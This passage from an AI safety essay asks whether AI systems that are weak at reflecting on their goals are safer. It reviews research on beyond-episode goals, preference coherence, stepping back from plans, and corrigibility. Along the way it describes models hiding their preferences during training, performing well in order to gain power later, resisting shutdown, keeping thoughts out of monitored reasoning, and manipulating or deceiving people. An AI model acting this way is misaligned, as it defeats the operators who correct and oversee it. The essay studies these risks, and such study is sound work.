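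Whether the model or the training process simplifies the model's values matters for the hopeful argument. Ngo describes both possibilities. In the first, the model reasons about which new values would best sum up its old ones, which is reflection on values by any standard. In the second, training simplifies the values. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and a network that seems to have stopped improving will sometimes become far better at new cases after much more training. Researchers call this *grokking*, and the usual explanation is that the network has replaced many separate answers with a general rule. If the same thing happened to values, a system could acquire one broad goal in place of ten narrow ones without having thought about any of them.

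Ngo agrees that this is very speculative. When he wrote the essay, grokking was the closest thing to it that he knew of in AI systems. A commenter objected that people systematise their values mostly when they deliberately do moral philosophy, so the human examples give no reason to expect a training algorithm to do the same. The commenter also asked why a mind that cared about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that merely summed them up, instead of using the summary as a rule of thumb and checking it against the originals. Ngo replied that the original values often conflict, and that they don't define a right answer when they do, so a capable mind has a reason to replace them.

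The point about moral philosophy is a good one and favours the optimist, but some evidence counts against the optimist. Brown and Young's maze agents ranked unfamiliar objects consistently without any philosophy, so training can turn a narrow target into a more general standard. However, that standard didn't extend any further into the future than the agents' training goals did.

### Longer goals without reflection

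A goal could also outlast the episode because nothing limits it to the episode. "Solve the problem I've been given" has no time limit, and a mathematician who doesn't finish a proof today still hopes that somebody will. Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as its developers do. It might learn that it has 100 clicks to finish a job, but a limit on clicks doesn't determine whether the model cares about what happens next week. He thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

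Developers can counter such goals by offering a coin-collecting model a choice between a few coins now and many after the episode, then training it not to wait. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, it might take the few coins now to hide its real preference. Training could quite plausibly leave a mild wish that outlasts the task. A wish strong enough to make the system give up reward is much less plausible, unless the system conceals it. Weak reflection doesn't protect against either kind of wish, because an AI that never examines its goals won't notice that one of them has no end point.

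Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen a model's short-term goal because doing so increases reward. A model with a long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, so that it survives with its goal intact. But training proceeds by tiny adjustments, each of which has to increase reward. For comparison, if a man mostly wants to spend time with his family this week, no tiny adjustment to his brain would turn him into a longtermist. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, partly because people are bad at judging what small steps can achieve in a system with billions of parameters. The model would need to reason shrewdly about means, but it wouldn't have to evaluate whether its goal was worth having.

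Longer episodes are a more ordinary route. If developers score a month of work by its results, training rewards attention to the whole month. It still penalizes a model that sacrifices this month's results for something later, just as it does in a five-minute episode. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model practice at predicting distant consequences and planning around them, though he calls part of this a hazy intuition. Whether the goal outlasts the month may not matter much to an operator, since an agent whose goal lasts only a month already has reason to seize control of its own scoring if it can do so within that time.

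Developers don't have time to run many year-long episodes. If they want a model to maximise a company's profits over several years, they may instead reward each day's work by the profit they expect it to bring. The model might learn to pursue a high estimate, or the profit itself. In the second case, people have deliberately given it a beyond-episode goal. It may not be exactly the goal they intended, because a rater who can see that a plan will probably make money in three years may not see that it will also poison a river. This route is fairly plausible, because companies want long-term results and have few other ways to train for them.

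Memory could carry an aim from one task to the next, even if the model only ever pursues the current task. Suppose the drug designer ends a project by writing in its notes, "Keep some laboratory credit in reserve, because approvals are slow." The next project begins with the notes, so the system saves a little credit and writes the advice down again. After ten projects it has a large reserve that no chemist asked for. Each step was a sensible use of a note, and the aim was stored in the file. The aim could also fade as notes pile up and contradict each other, and an operator who reads the file can delete the line. The mechanism needs only abilities that language-model agents already have, so small cases are likely. It is much less certain that the mechanism would ever sustain an ambitious aim, and testing this would require experiments that follow agents through many connected tasks. If developers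 added up reward across those tasks, the tasks would become one long episode, and training would directly favour aims that spanned them.

The most certain source of goals that outlast the task is a user who asks for them. Someone can put "keep my company profitable for the next ten years" in the prompt, and a loop will keep that instruction in the model's context for as long as the program runs. Carlsmith thinks developers may come to rely on such agents for very long projects, because nobody has to train the model on the distant result. Safety training also teaches models to consider distant outcomes, since a company wants its model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

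If a goal supplied by a user counts as a long-range goal, line 2 of the hopeful argument is false, because a system can pursue such a goal for years without reflecting on its values. The optimist can reply that the goal still belongs to the user and will lapse when the user withdraws it. That may be true, but an agent told to maximise profit over ten years could work out that being shut down in the second year would reduce that profit. Line 2 could still be true of long-range goals that nobody supplied.

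In 2023, Carlsmith considered training a somewhat better-than-human model on long and varied real-world tasks, assuming the model pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. His overall estimate was about a 25% chance that such a model would be performing well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. A model can't do that without a beyond-episode goal, so he must think such goals are at least that likely under the same conditions. But those conditions include coherent pursuit of goals, which the optimist doubts.

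### How models rank outcomes

Some researchers think that long-range values have already begun to appear. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to get a probability for each choice.

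Like Brown and Young, they then measured coherence by fitting scores to some choices and using them to predict others. Here each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², because a model doesn't always answer in the same way. The probability that it prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If a kayak has an average score of 1 and a parrot 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

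Larger models had more coherent preferences. A model's preferences are circular if it prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing by coin flip would produce such circles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models they appeared in less than 1%. Larger models also acted on their rankings more often when answering open-ended questions. For example, they were more likely to name the painting they had ranked highest when asked which one they would save from a burning museum. The largest models chose their highest-ranked option on more than 60% of such questions.

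According to the hopeful argument, this kind of coherence requires reflection, but the study cannot show where the coherence came from. Larger models also tend to be better at judging philosophical arguments, so an optimist could say that they are more coherent because they reflect better. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining text plays a large part, since the preferences of larger models also resemble one another more closely.

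The researchers tested how models value the future by asking them to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. For each delay, they worked out what future sum a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a delay of n months divides the value of money by 1 + kn, for some constant k. The answers were a poor fit for an exponential curve, which the constant discount factor in reinforcement learning would produce. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

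Mazeika and colleagues call this highly significant, because a hyperbolic curve gives more weight to the distant future than an exponential one. If both curves halve the value of money after one year, then after five years the exponential curve leaves 3% of the value and the hyperbolic curve leaves 17%.

But a hyperbolic discounter is bad at sticking to plans. On the same curve, $1,800 in a year is worth $900 today, so the model takes $1,000 now instead. If both payments are four years further off, the $1,800 is worth $300 today and the $1,000 is worth $200, so the model plans to wait for the larger one. When the four years are up, it faces the original choice again and takes the $1,000. A system that discounted its goals this way would abandon long-range plans just as they were about to succeed, much as Hortense tries to cancel her operation when Tuesday comes. The payments in the test were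 also hypothetical, and the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. The models may just have learned how people talk about money, since people discount hyperbolically too.

Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank those futures alongside other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to futures that reversed their stronger preferences. The researchers point out that this does not show that models actively resist changes to their values. In a separate experiment, a model that reasoned about its own values did act to preserve them.

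### Answers that depend on the question

Critics doubt that such answers reveal values at all. *Utility Engineering* claimed that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" every time. They also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as listing the answers in reverse order, often shifted models' responses by more than people's responses typically differ between countries.

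*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that neutral answers are common well beyond this subject. Forcing models to choose had hidden how often they were undecided. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These results undermine the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. They weaken the general claim of coherence less, because valuing every life equally is consistent, although answering "depends" gives no ranking at all. But an agent at work can't always answer "depends". If the drug designer has to choose between two groups of patients who need a compound, and has only enough for one trial, a slight leaning that disappears when a neutral answer is available could decide which group gets it.

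*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested trade-offs instead of rankings. A model was told to earn as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and it earned the number it chose. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or closer human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that cared about the penalty should choose 3 when the penalty is mild and stop choosing it once the penalty is severe. Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, only four or five showed a coherent pattern of this kind (the paper gives both figures), and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

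The researchers conclude that current models lack a unified set of preferences. That is a fair conclusion about preferences regarding a model's own fate, but a model that took 3 points whatever the penalty would also show no trade-off, while following its instructions with complete consistency. Mikaelson and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to long-range goals, varying whether the model was playing a final round or had more rounds to come. A model that avoided shutdown to earn future points should have avoided it more when rounds remained. The models' choices did not fit that strategy.

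### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these experiments, the answers had no consequences for the model, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to begin whichever task they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same job, models chose the shorter one more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred explaining a concept to giving relationship advice, and all 20 tended to avoid questions that required an ethical judgement.

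More capable models again had circular preferences less often, at least when choosing between questions. Across the 20 models, the correlation between capability and the rate of circular preferences was −0.67. Part of this arose because some models tended to pick the option in a particular position, first or second. Without the models that did this most, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For professional tasks it was −0.25, which chance could easily explain.

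Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain many of these preferences, since developers reward models for doing tedious work. They couldn't trace where the preferences came from because they had no models that had only been pretrained to compare against. But neither a dislike of alphabetical order nor a tidy ranking of tasks gives a system anything to pursue once the tasks are done.

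The researchers also gave the models some "free time" with a computer and web access, which is close to observing what an agent does after its work ends. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. More capable models were more active, but they also moved between more topics in a session, whereas a system with one overriding aim should move between fewer. This is somewhat reassuring, but each session lasted at most ten turns and started on a fresh machine, so a model with a longer project would have had no way to continue it.

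## Would the inability to examine goals last as AI gets better at long tasks?

A model that works for ten turns on a fresh machine has little occasion to ask why it does what its users want. An agent that works for months and keeps notes will have far more. The hopeful argument depends on AI remaining excellent at research without ever questioning its goals. But good researchers question their plans all the time, and the habit may spread to the goals behind those plans. An AI that is weak at philosophy might also examine its goals badly rather than leave them alone.

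### From failed plans to top-level goals

Goals have *reflective stability* if a system would keep them after examining them, even if it could change them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, an early 2024 essay by James Lucassen, says that most work on alignment doesn't aim for this property. Developers who train a chatbot to be friendly make it friendly more often and harder to provoke, but they don't predict what it would value after thinking about friendliness for a year. Lucassen calls the result *unreflective alignment* and thinks it is probably the more promising approach, because goals that survive reflection are very hard to get right. However, certain "forbidden thoughts" could make the AI unsafe, so something has to keep it from thinking them. An optimist could hope that weakness at philosophy will prevent those thoughts.

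In a later paper with the same title, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) explain how ordinary competence might lead an AI to those thoughts. We can picture an agent's plans as a stack in which each line serves the one above it. The drug designer's stack might look like this:

1. Do what the chemist asks.
2. Deliver a compound fit for animal trials.
3. Make compound 7 dissolve better in water.
4. Attach an extra chemical group to compound 7.

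Suppose every group the agent tries stops the compound from binding to its protein. The agent removes line 4, looks at line 3 again and decides to make a salt of the compound instead. If no salt works, it removes line 3 as well, returns to line 2 and switches to compound 9. Lucassen calls this *stepping back*.

An agent has to judge when to step back and reconsider its plan. A synthesis with ten options at each of six stages has a million possible routes. An agent that changed its first choice only after every route from it had failed would try 100,000 routes before doing so, while one that returned to the beginning after every setback would never get far along any route. The ideal rule, which the paper calls *counterfactual priority change*, is to step back whenever doing so would change what the agent does next. If it steps back sooner, it wastes time confirming its plan, and if it steps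 back later, it keeps working on something it would drop after a moment's thought.

The same rule applies to line 1. Suppose the agent obeys the chemist only because it has never considered why, and would stop if it did. Stepping back from line 1 would then change what it does next, so the rule requires the agent to step back. The rule therefore requires the agent to examine any goal that is safe only while unexamined.

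The argument as a whole has four steps.

1. Long tasks require an agent to step back at the right times.
2. Almost every task gives practice at stepping back, so the agent learns a general habit.
3. A general habit will lead it to step back from its top-level goals too.
4. Goals that were safe only because the agent had not examined them may then change.

Lucassen illustrates the second step by imagining half a minute in which he abandons a proof, leaves his problem set to get a snack, and tries several ways of finding a light switch in the dark. He illustrates the fourth with an analogy to people. Many would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a bridge to stop it, and they can't say why the method should matter. Those who try to resolve the conflict usually look for a simple principle rather than the smallest possible change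 to their views, and that principle may have startling consequences elsewhere. An AI whose values are a collection of rules of thumb might do the same, and if it was poor at philosophy, it would be less likely to notice that its principle was bad.

Step 3 seems the weakest. An agent can't know what it would conclude about a goal before examining it, so in practice it has to rely on signs such as repeated failure to decide when to look. The drug designer sees plenty of failed syntheses, but its training has consistently rewarded it for doing what the chemist asks, so it might learn to examine every goal except obedience.

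Lucassen himself gives three reasons to doubt the argument. It needs all four steps to be right, and if each had an independent 80% chance, the whole would have only a 41% chance. Past claims that AI would never do some task without some humanlike way of thinking have often been wrong. People are also a counterexample, since they do useful research but seldom reconsider their priorities at the right moment.

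A commenter on *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* answered this last point by arguing that everyday plans rarely fail badly enough to make people rethink their lives, but difficult research often fails completely. Lucassen started to reply that his own failures in alignment research had never made him question whether he should be doing it at all, then realised that they had.

### Tests of stepping back

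In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues ran three tests on models of the GPT-4 generation. Two gave the models a reason to change approach. In one, the models solved quadratic equations, where a solver who can't factor x² + 3x + 1, for example, should soon give up factoring and use the quadratic formula. The other was a *three-armed bandit*, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses one of three levers and has to learn which gives the best rewards. The third tested whether models would change circular preferences in the card game Dominion.

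Across the tests, larger and more capable models reconsidered their preferences more and held them less stably, as the argument predicts. But being ready to make preferences consistent in a card game is different from being able to revise a final goal, such as obedience.

Later work supports the link between training and a model's tendency to reconsider, at least for steps in reasoning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a model with only pretraining spontaneously reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6% of cases on a set of maths problems. Models trained on the output of systems that had learned by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers did so much more often, without first being taught philosophy.

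But models that reflect on their work don't necessarily do it well. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight models reflected on failed attempts at an open-ended task and tried again. Their pass rates rose, but they repeated the same type of failure in 85% of 567 attempts. Telling a model to retry worked about as well as some prompts that asked for reflection, so part of the gain may have come from just trying again.

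*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that in all five models tested, a second, reflective pass moved the reasoning closer to the model's typical answer to that question, while human reasoning moved slightly further away. The researchers measured this distance by representing each piece of reasoning as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together.

This moderately supports the optimistic view. If reflection on goals works in the same way, a model that examines its reasons for obeying will mostly return to the answer that its training made typical. But the protection would then depend on a defect that developers are trying to remove, because a research agent that repeats its mistakes is not very useful.

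### An assistant that asks why it obeys

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines how a more capable assistant might trace its goals back to the top-level one. The assistant, SuperClaude, is helpful, honest and kind, works on long projects and remembers some of its conclusions. While collecting reviews of a product, it finishes separating real reviews from fake ones and asks itself why it was doing that. It answers that it was trying to judge the product, then asks why again and answers that the user requested it. Usually it then hands over the results. But it might also ask, "Why was I following that user-suggested goal?" and find no answer except that it just does.

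Herd sees a practical reason for SuperClaude to examine its own goals. A neural network represents its goals imprecisely, and a system that misunderstands its goals will pursue them badly. Developers also train such systems to work out what users really want and whether each subgoal still serves its purpose. No sharp line separates that skill from asking what the system itself is ultimately for.

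Herd also gives several reasons to expect nothing alarming. An agent has little reason to question its top-level goal if the only possible result is a different goal, because changing goals could stop it from achieving the one it has. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. SuperClaude might also conclude that it has no goals of its own and keep following instructions. And a kind system may reach kind conclusions, just as a kind ten-year-old usually grows into a kind adult. Herd trusts this comparison less, because children have brain mechanisms for empathy that keep working while they think, which language models lack.

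Reinforcement learning also gives some protection. An agent that drops its assignment halfway through earns no reward, so training discourages changing goals. Herd objects that this pressure fades as goal changes become rare, so training suppresses them only about as far as the training tasks require, and a new situation might bring them back. Such training also teaches a system to stick to whatever goal it has for the length of a task, including one it has just reinterpreted.

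Developers could provoke this kind of reasoning during training and penalise it. Herd thinks that might work, but doubts that companies in a race would do it thoroughly enough. The training would have to produce a model that is brilliant at theorising about every system except itself. Developers could also monitor the model's written reasoning, though a capable model might learn to keep such thoughts out of it.

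Memory makes it more important that the inability be thorough. Suppose an agent has one chance in 10,000 of questioning its instructions during each task. Over 10,000 independent tasks, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that starts afresh each time will forget the thought, but one that records its conclusion may act on it in every later task.

An agent's thinking about its goals might even become hard to reverse. Herd compares today's assistants to a liquid that takes the shape of each user's request. An agent with several open-ended goals might realise that they compete for its time, and that a later version of itself could neglect the most important ones. It would then have reason to rank its goals and protect the ranking, and its goals would become fixed. Herd once hoped that this shift into reflective stability would preserve the instructions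 people had given. He now thinks an agent would probably want to check which goals really mattered before fixing them, and that the danger lies in that check.

Herd acknowledges that his evidence is slight. In one long conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 could follow every part of the argument but needed a lot of prodding to explore it in depth. However, with little prompting, it brought up the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. In September 2025, Herd could find no experiment that directly studied what happens when models reason about their goals, and he named work by Lucassen and colleagues as the closest.

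*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes somewhat closer. The experiment let six models rewrite their own *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model had nine runs, some with no assigned aim and others with the aim of making itself happier, or better in whatever sense it chose.

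The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, Opus 4.5 usually after one to three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one of the other eight to 101 versions, and the model kept adding material such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis. All six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity as their stated values, even in the longest run.

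That is some comfort to anyone who fears that a model will discard its values as soon as it can edit them. But Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved, and rewriting a prompt does not change the network's parameters. GPT-4o's long run also counts against optimism, since poor judgement about ends did not stop it from changing its own instructions. It kept changing them because it never recognised that further changes were pointless.

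### Goals written down for a successor

An agent might also examine its goals because it wants to keep them. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system able to improve itself has a strong reason to do so, since it will benefit from a better design for as long as it exists. But a careless change could alter its goals for just as long. Later changes are unlikely to preserve goals that are only implicit in a complex program, so the system has reason to work out what its goals are and make them explicit.

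Suppose the chemist asks the drug designer to train its own successor. For years it has favoured slightly safer compounds over slightly stronger ones, but this preference exists only in its habits. To make the successor choose the same way, it has to study its past choices and write down a rule.

The rule also has to be consistent. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro points out that someone with circular preferences among three cities would keep driving from one to the next, wasting fuel. A system inspecting its own design would have reason to look for all such inconsistencies, whereas competitors exploit only the ones they happen to find.

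This argument is entirely about means, so it applies directly to the optimist's system. The drug designer has to describe its goals, which it can do without asking whether they are worth pursuing, but it might describe them wrongly. If it summarised its habits as "minimise toxicity", its successor could recommend compounds that do nothing.

The forum thread *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* raises a good objection. Some programs happen to make intelligent decisions without any explicit goal in their design, and it is unclear why such a program would try to stabilise its goals. Chess engines, for example, play very well and never try to do this. People may find the idea of stabilising goals natural only because they think in words and have a word for "goals". One participant also doubted that an agent would have to spell out its goals to pass them on, just as someone can write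 down a composite number without knowing its factors.

The point about words is weaker now than it was against earlier programs. Language-model agents reason in text, keep notes and write instructions for other agents. They often have to put a goal into words because the next agent in the chain will read only what they write.

### What reflection might do to a goal

People disagree about what would follow if AI systems do start to examine their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares think AI would become harder to predict. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a mind can judge its preferences only by its current preferences. For example, evolution selected people for spreading their genes as widely as possible, but on reflection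 people decided that they would rather love a few children.

An AI would likewise change in directions set by what it already valued. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of curiosity. People who notice their own curiosity usually like it and want to keep it. An AI that didn't like its curiosity might see it as a crude way of deciding which facts are worth finding out, replace it with a calculation, and lose something its developers had hoped would last. Small accidents could also matter. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their outlook to a single thought they had at about age six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day.

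Like Häggström, they also expect that an AI could examine a strange goal and keep it. Reflection could therefore leave a goal unchanged or transform it, and a developer would have to predict which. Weak reflection helps in this respect, because a developer who wants to know how the drug designer will behave next year has one fewer process to forecast.

Carlsmith thinks safety depends less on getting an AI's long-range goals exactly right. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown. A system could do this reliably even if its motives were somewhat strange, just as an image classifier can work well enough in practice without sorting every odd picture as a person would. He agrees that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he calls relying on such motives in smarter-than-human AI extremely dangerous.

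Developers might instead look for a goal that stays safe under examination. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes modifying an agent's goal to remove its usual reason for protecting that goal. The agent takes the actions that would be good under the original goal, except that it always accepts updates sent through approved channels. It then gains nothing by refusing them. An agent with exactly this goal could reason about it at length without finding a motive to resist correction. But developers would still have to train a system to have this goal, and the CoinRun agent shows that a system can learn something other than what its reward specified.

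### Protection and its price

The case for making AI better at philosophy rests on situations that its training didn't cover. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. He expects that AI will by default become able to do this as people would on reflection. He is more worried that it might not be disposed to, and might extend our concepts in some other way. Where ethics has no objectively right answer, people may want an AI to reason in a distinctively human way, and experiments can't check whether it does.

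His main example is manipulation. Suppose the drug-designing AI has to recruit patients for a trial and can predict how each of them will respond to any message. One honest wording would persuade 80% to enrol and another only 30%. Choosing the first may or may not be manipulative, and existing ethics offers little guidance for an adviser who can foresee every reaction. The AI could ask the chemist, but it can also predict which wording of the question would get a yes and which a no. An AI that is weak at philosophy would have to decide using whatever crude notion of manipulation it had picked up in training.

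Carlsmith thinks that AI systematically manipulating people could be an existential catastrophe, but also that many philosophical mistakes are survivable and that an AI can often ask people when it is unsure. Above all, an AI needs little philosophy to recognise the worst things it could do. It doesn't have to resolve any deep question to recognise that its developers would object to its killing people, copying itself to other servers or lying about its motives.

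That point supports the optimist, because a philosophically limited AI could understand the most important prohibitions perfectly well and might be less likely to argue itself out of them. Carlsmith mentions the opposite danger in a footnote, in which an AI committed to honesty reflects, decides that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and starts deceiving people.

But weak reflection only preserves the tendencies an AI already has, so the prohibitions have to come from training. If training has given the drug designer a firm aversion to deceiving its operators, weak reflection may help to keep it, but it will just as well keep a tendency to chase high scores and hide failures if training has instilled that instead.

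Whether the protection outweighs its drawbacks also depends on the work. It may do so for an agent that synthesises compounds under clear rules, which will seldom need a subtle concept of manipulation, but an agent that advises thousands of patients will need one constantly. Carlsmith suggests first building AI that doesn't go rogue, using it for tasks that don't depend on fine philosophical judgement, and then getting its help with the harder cases. He thinks manipulation may be an exception that can't wait, because even an AI that only assists researchers could be in a position to manipulate them.

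An AI could also lose this protection while it is still weak at philosophy. Asking "Why do I follow these instructions?" takes very little philosophical skill, much less than answering sensibly, and an agent that has learned to question failing plans may already have enough to ask. It could then reconsider whether to obey, reach a foolish answer, and lack the skill to notice that the answer is foolish.
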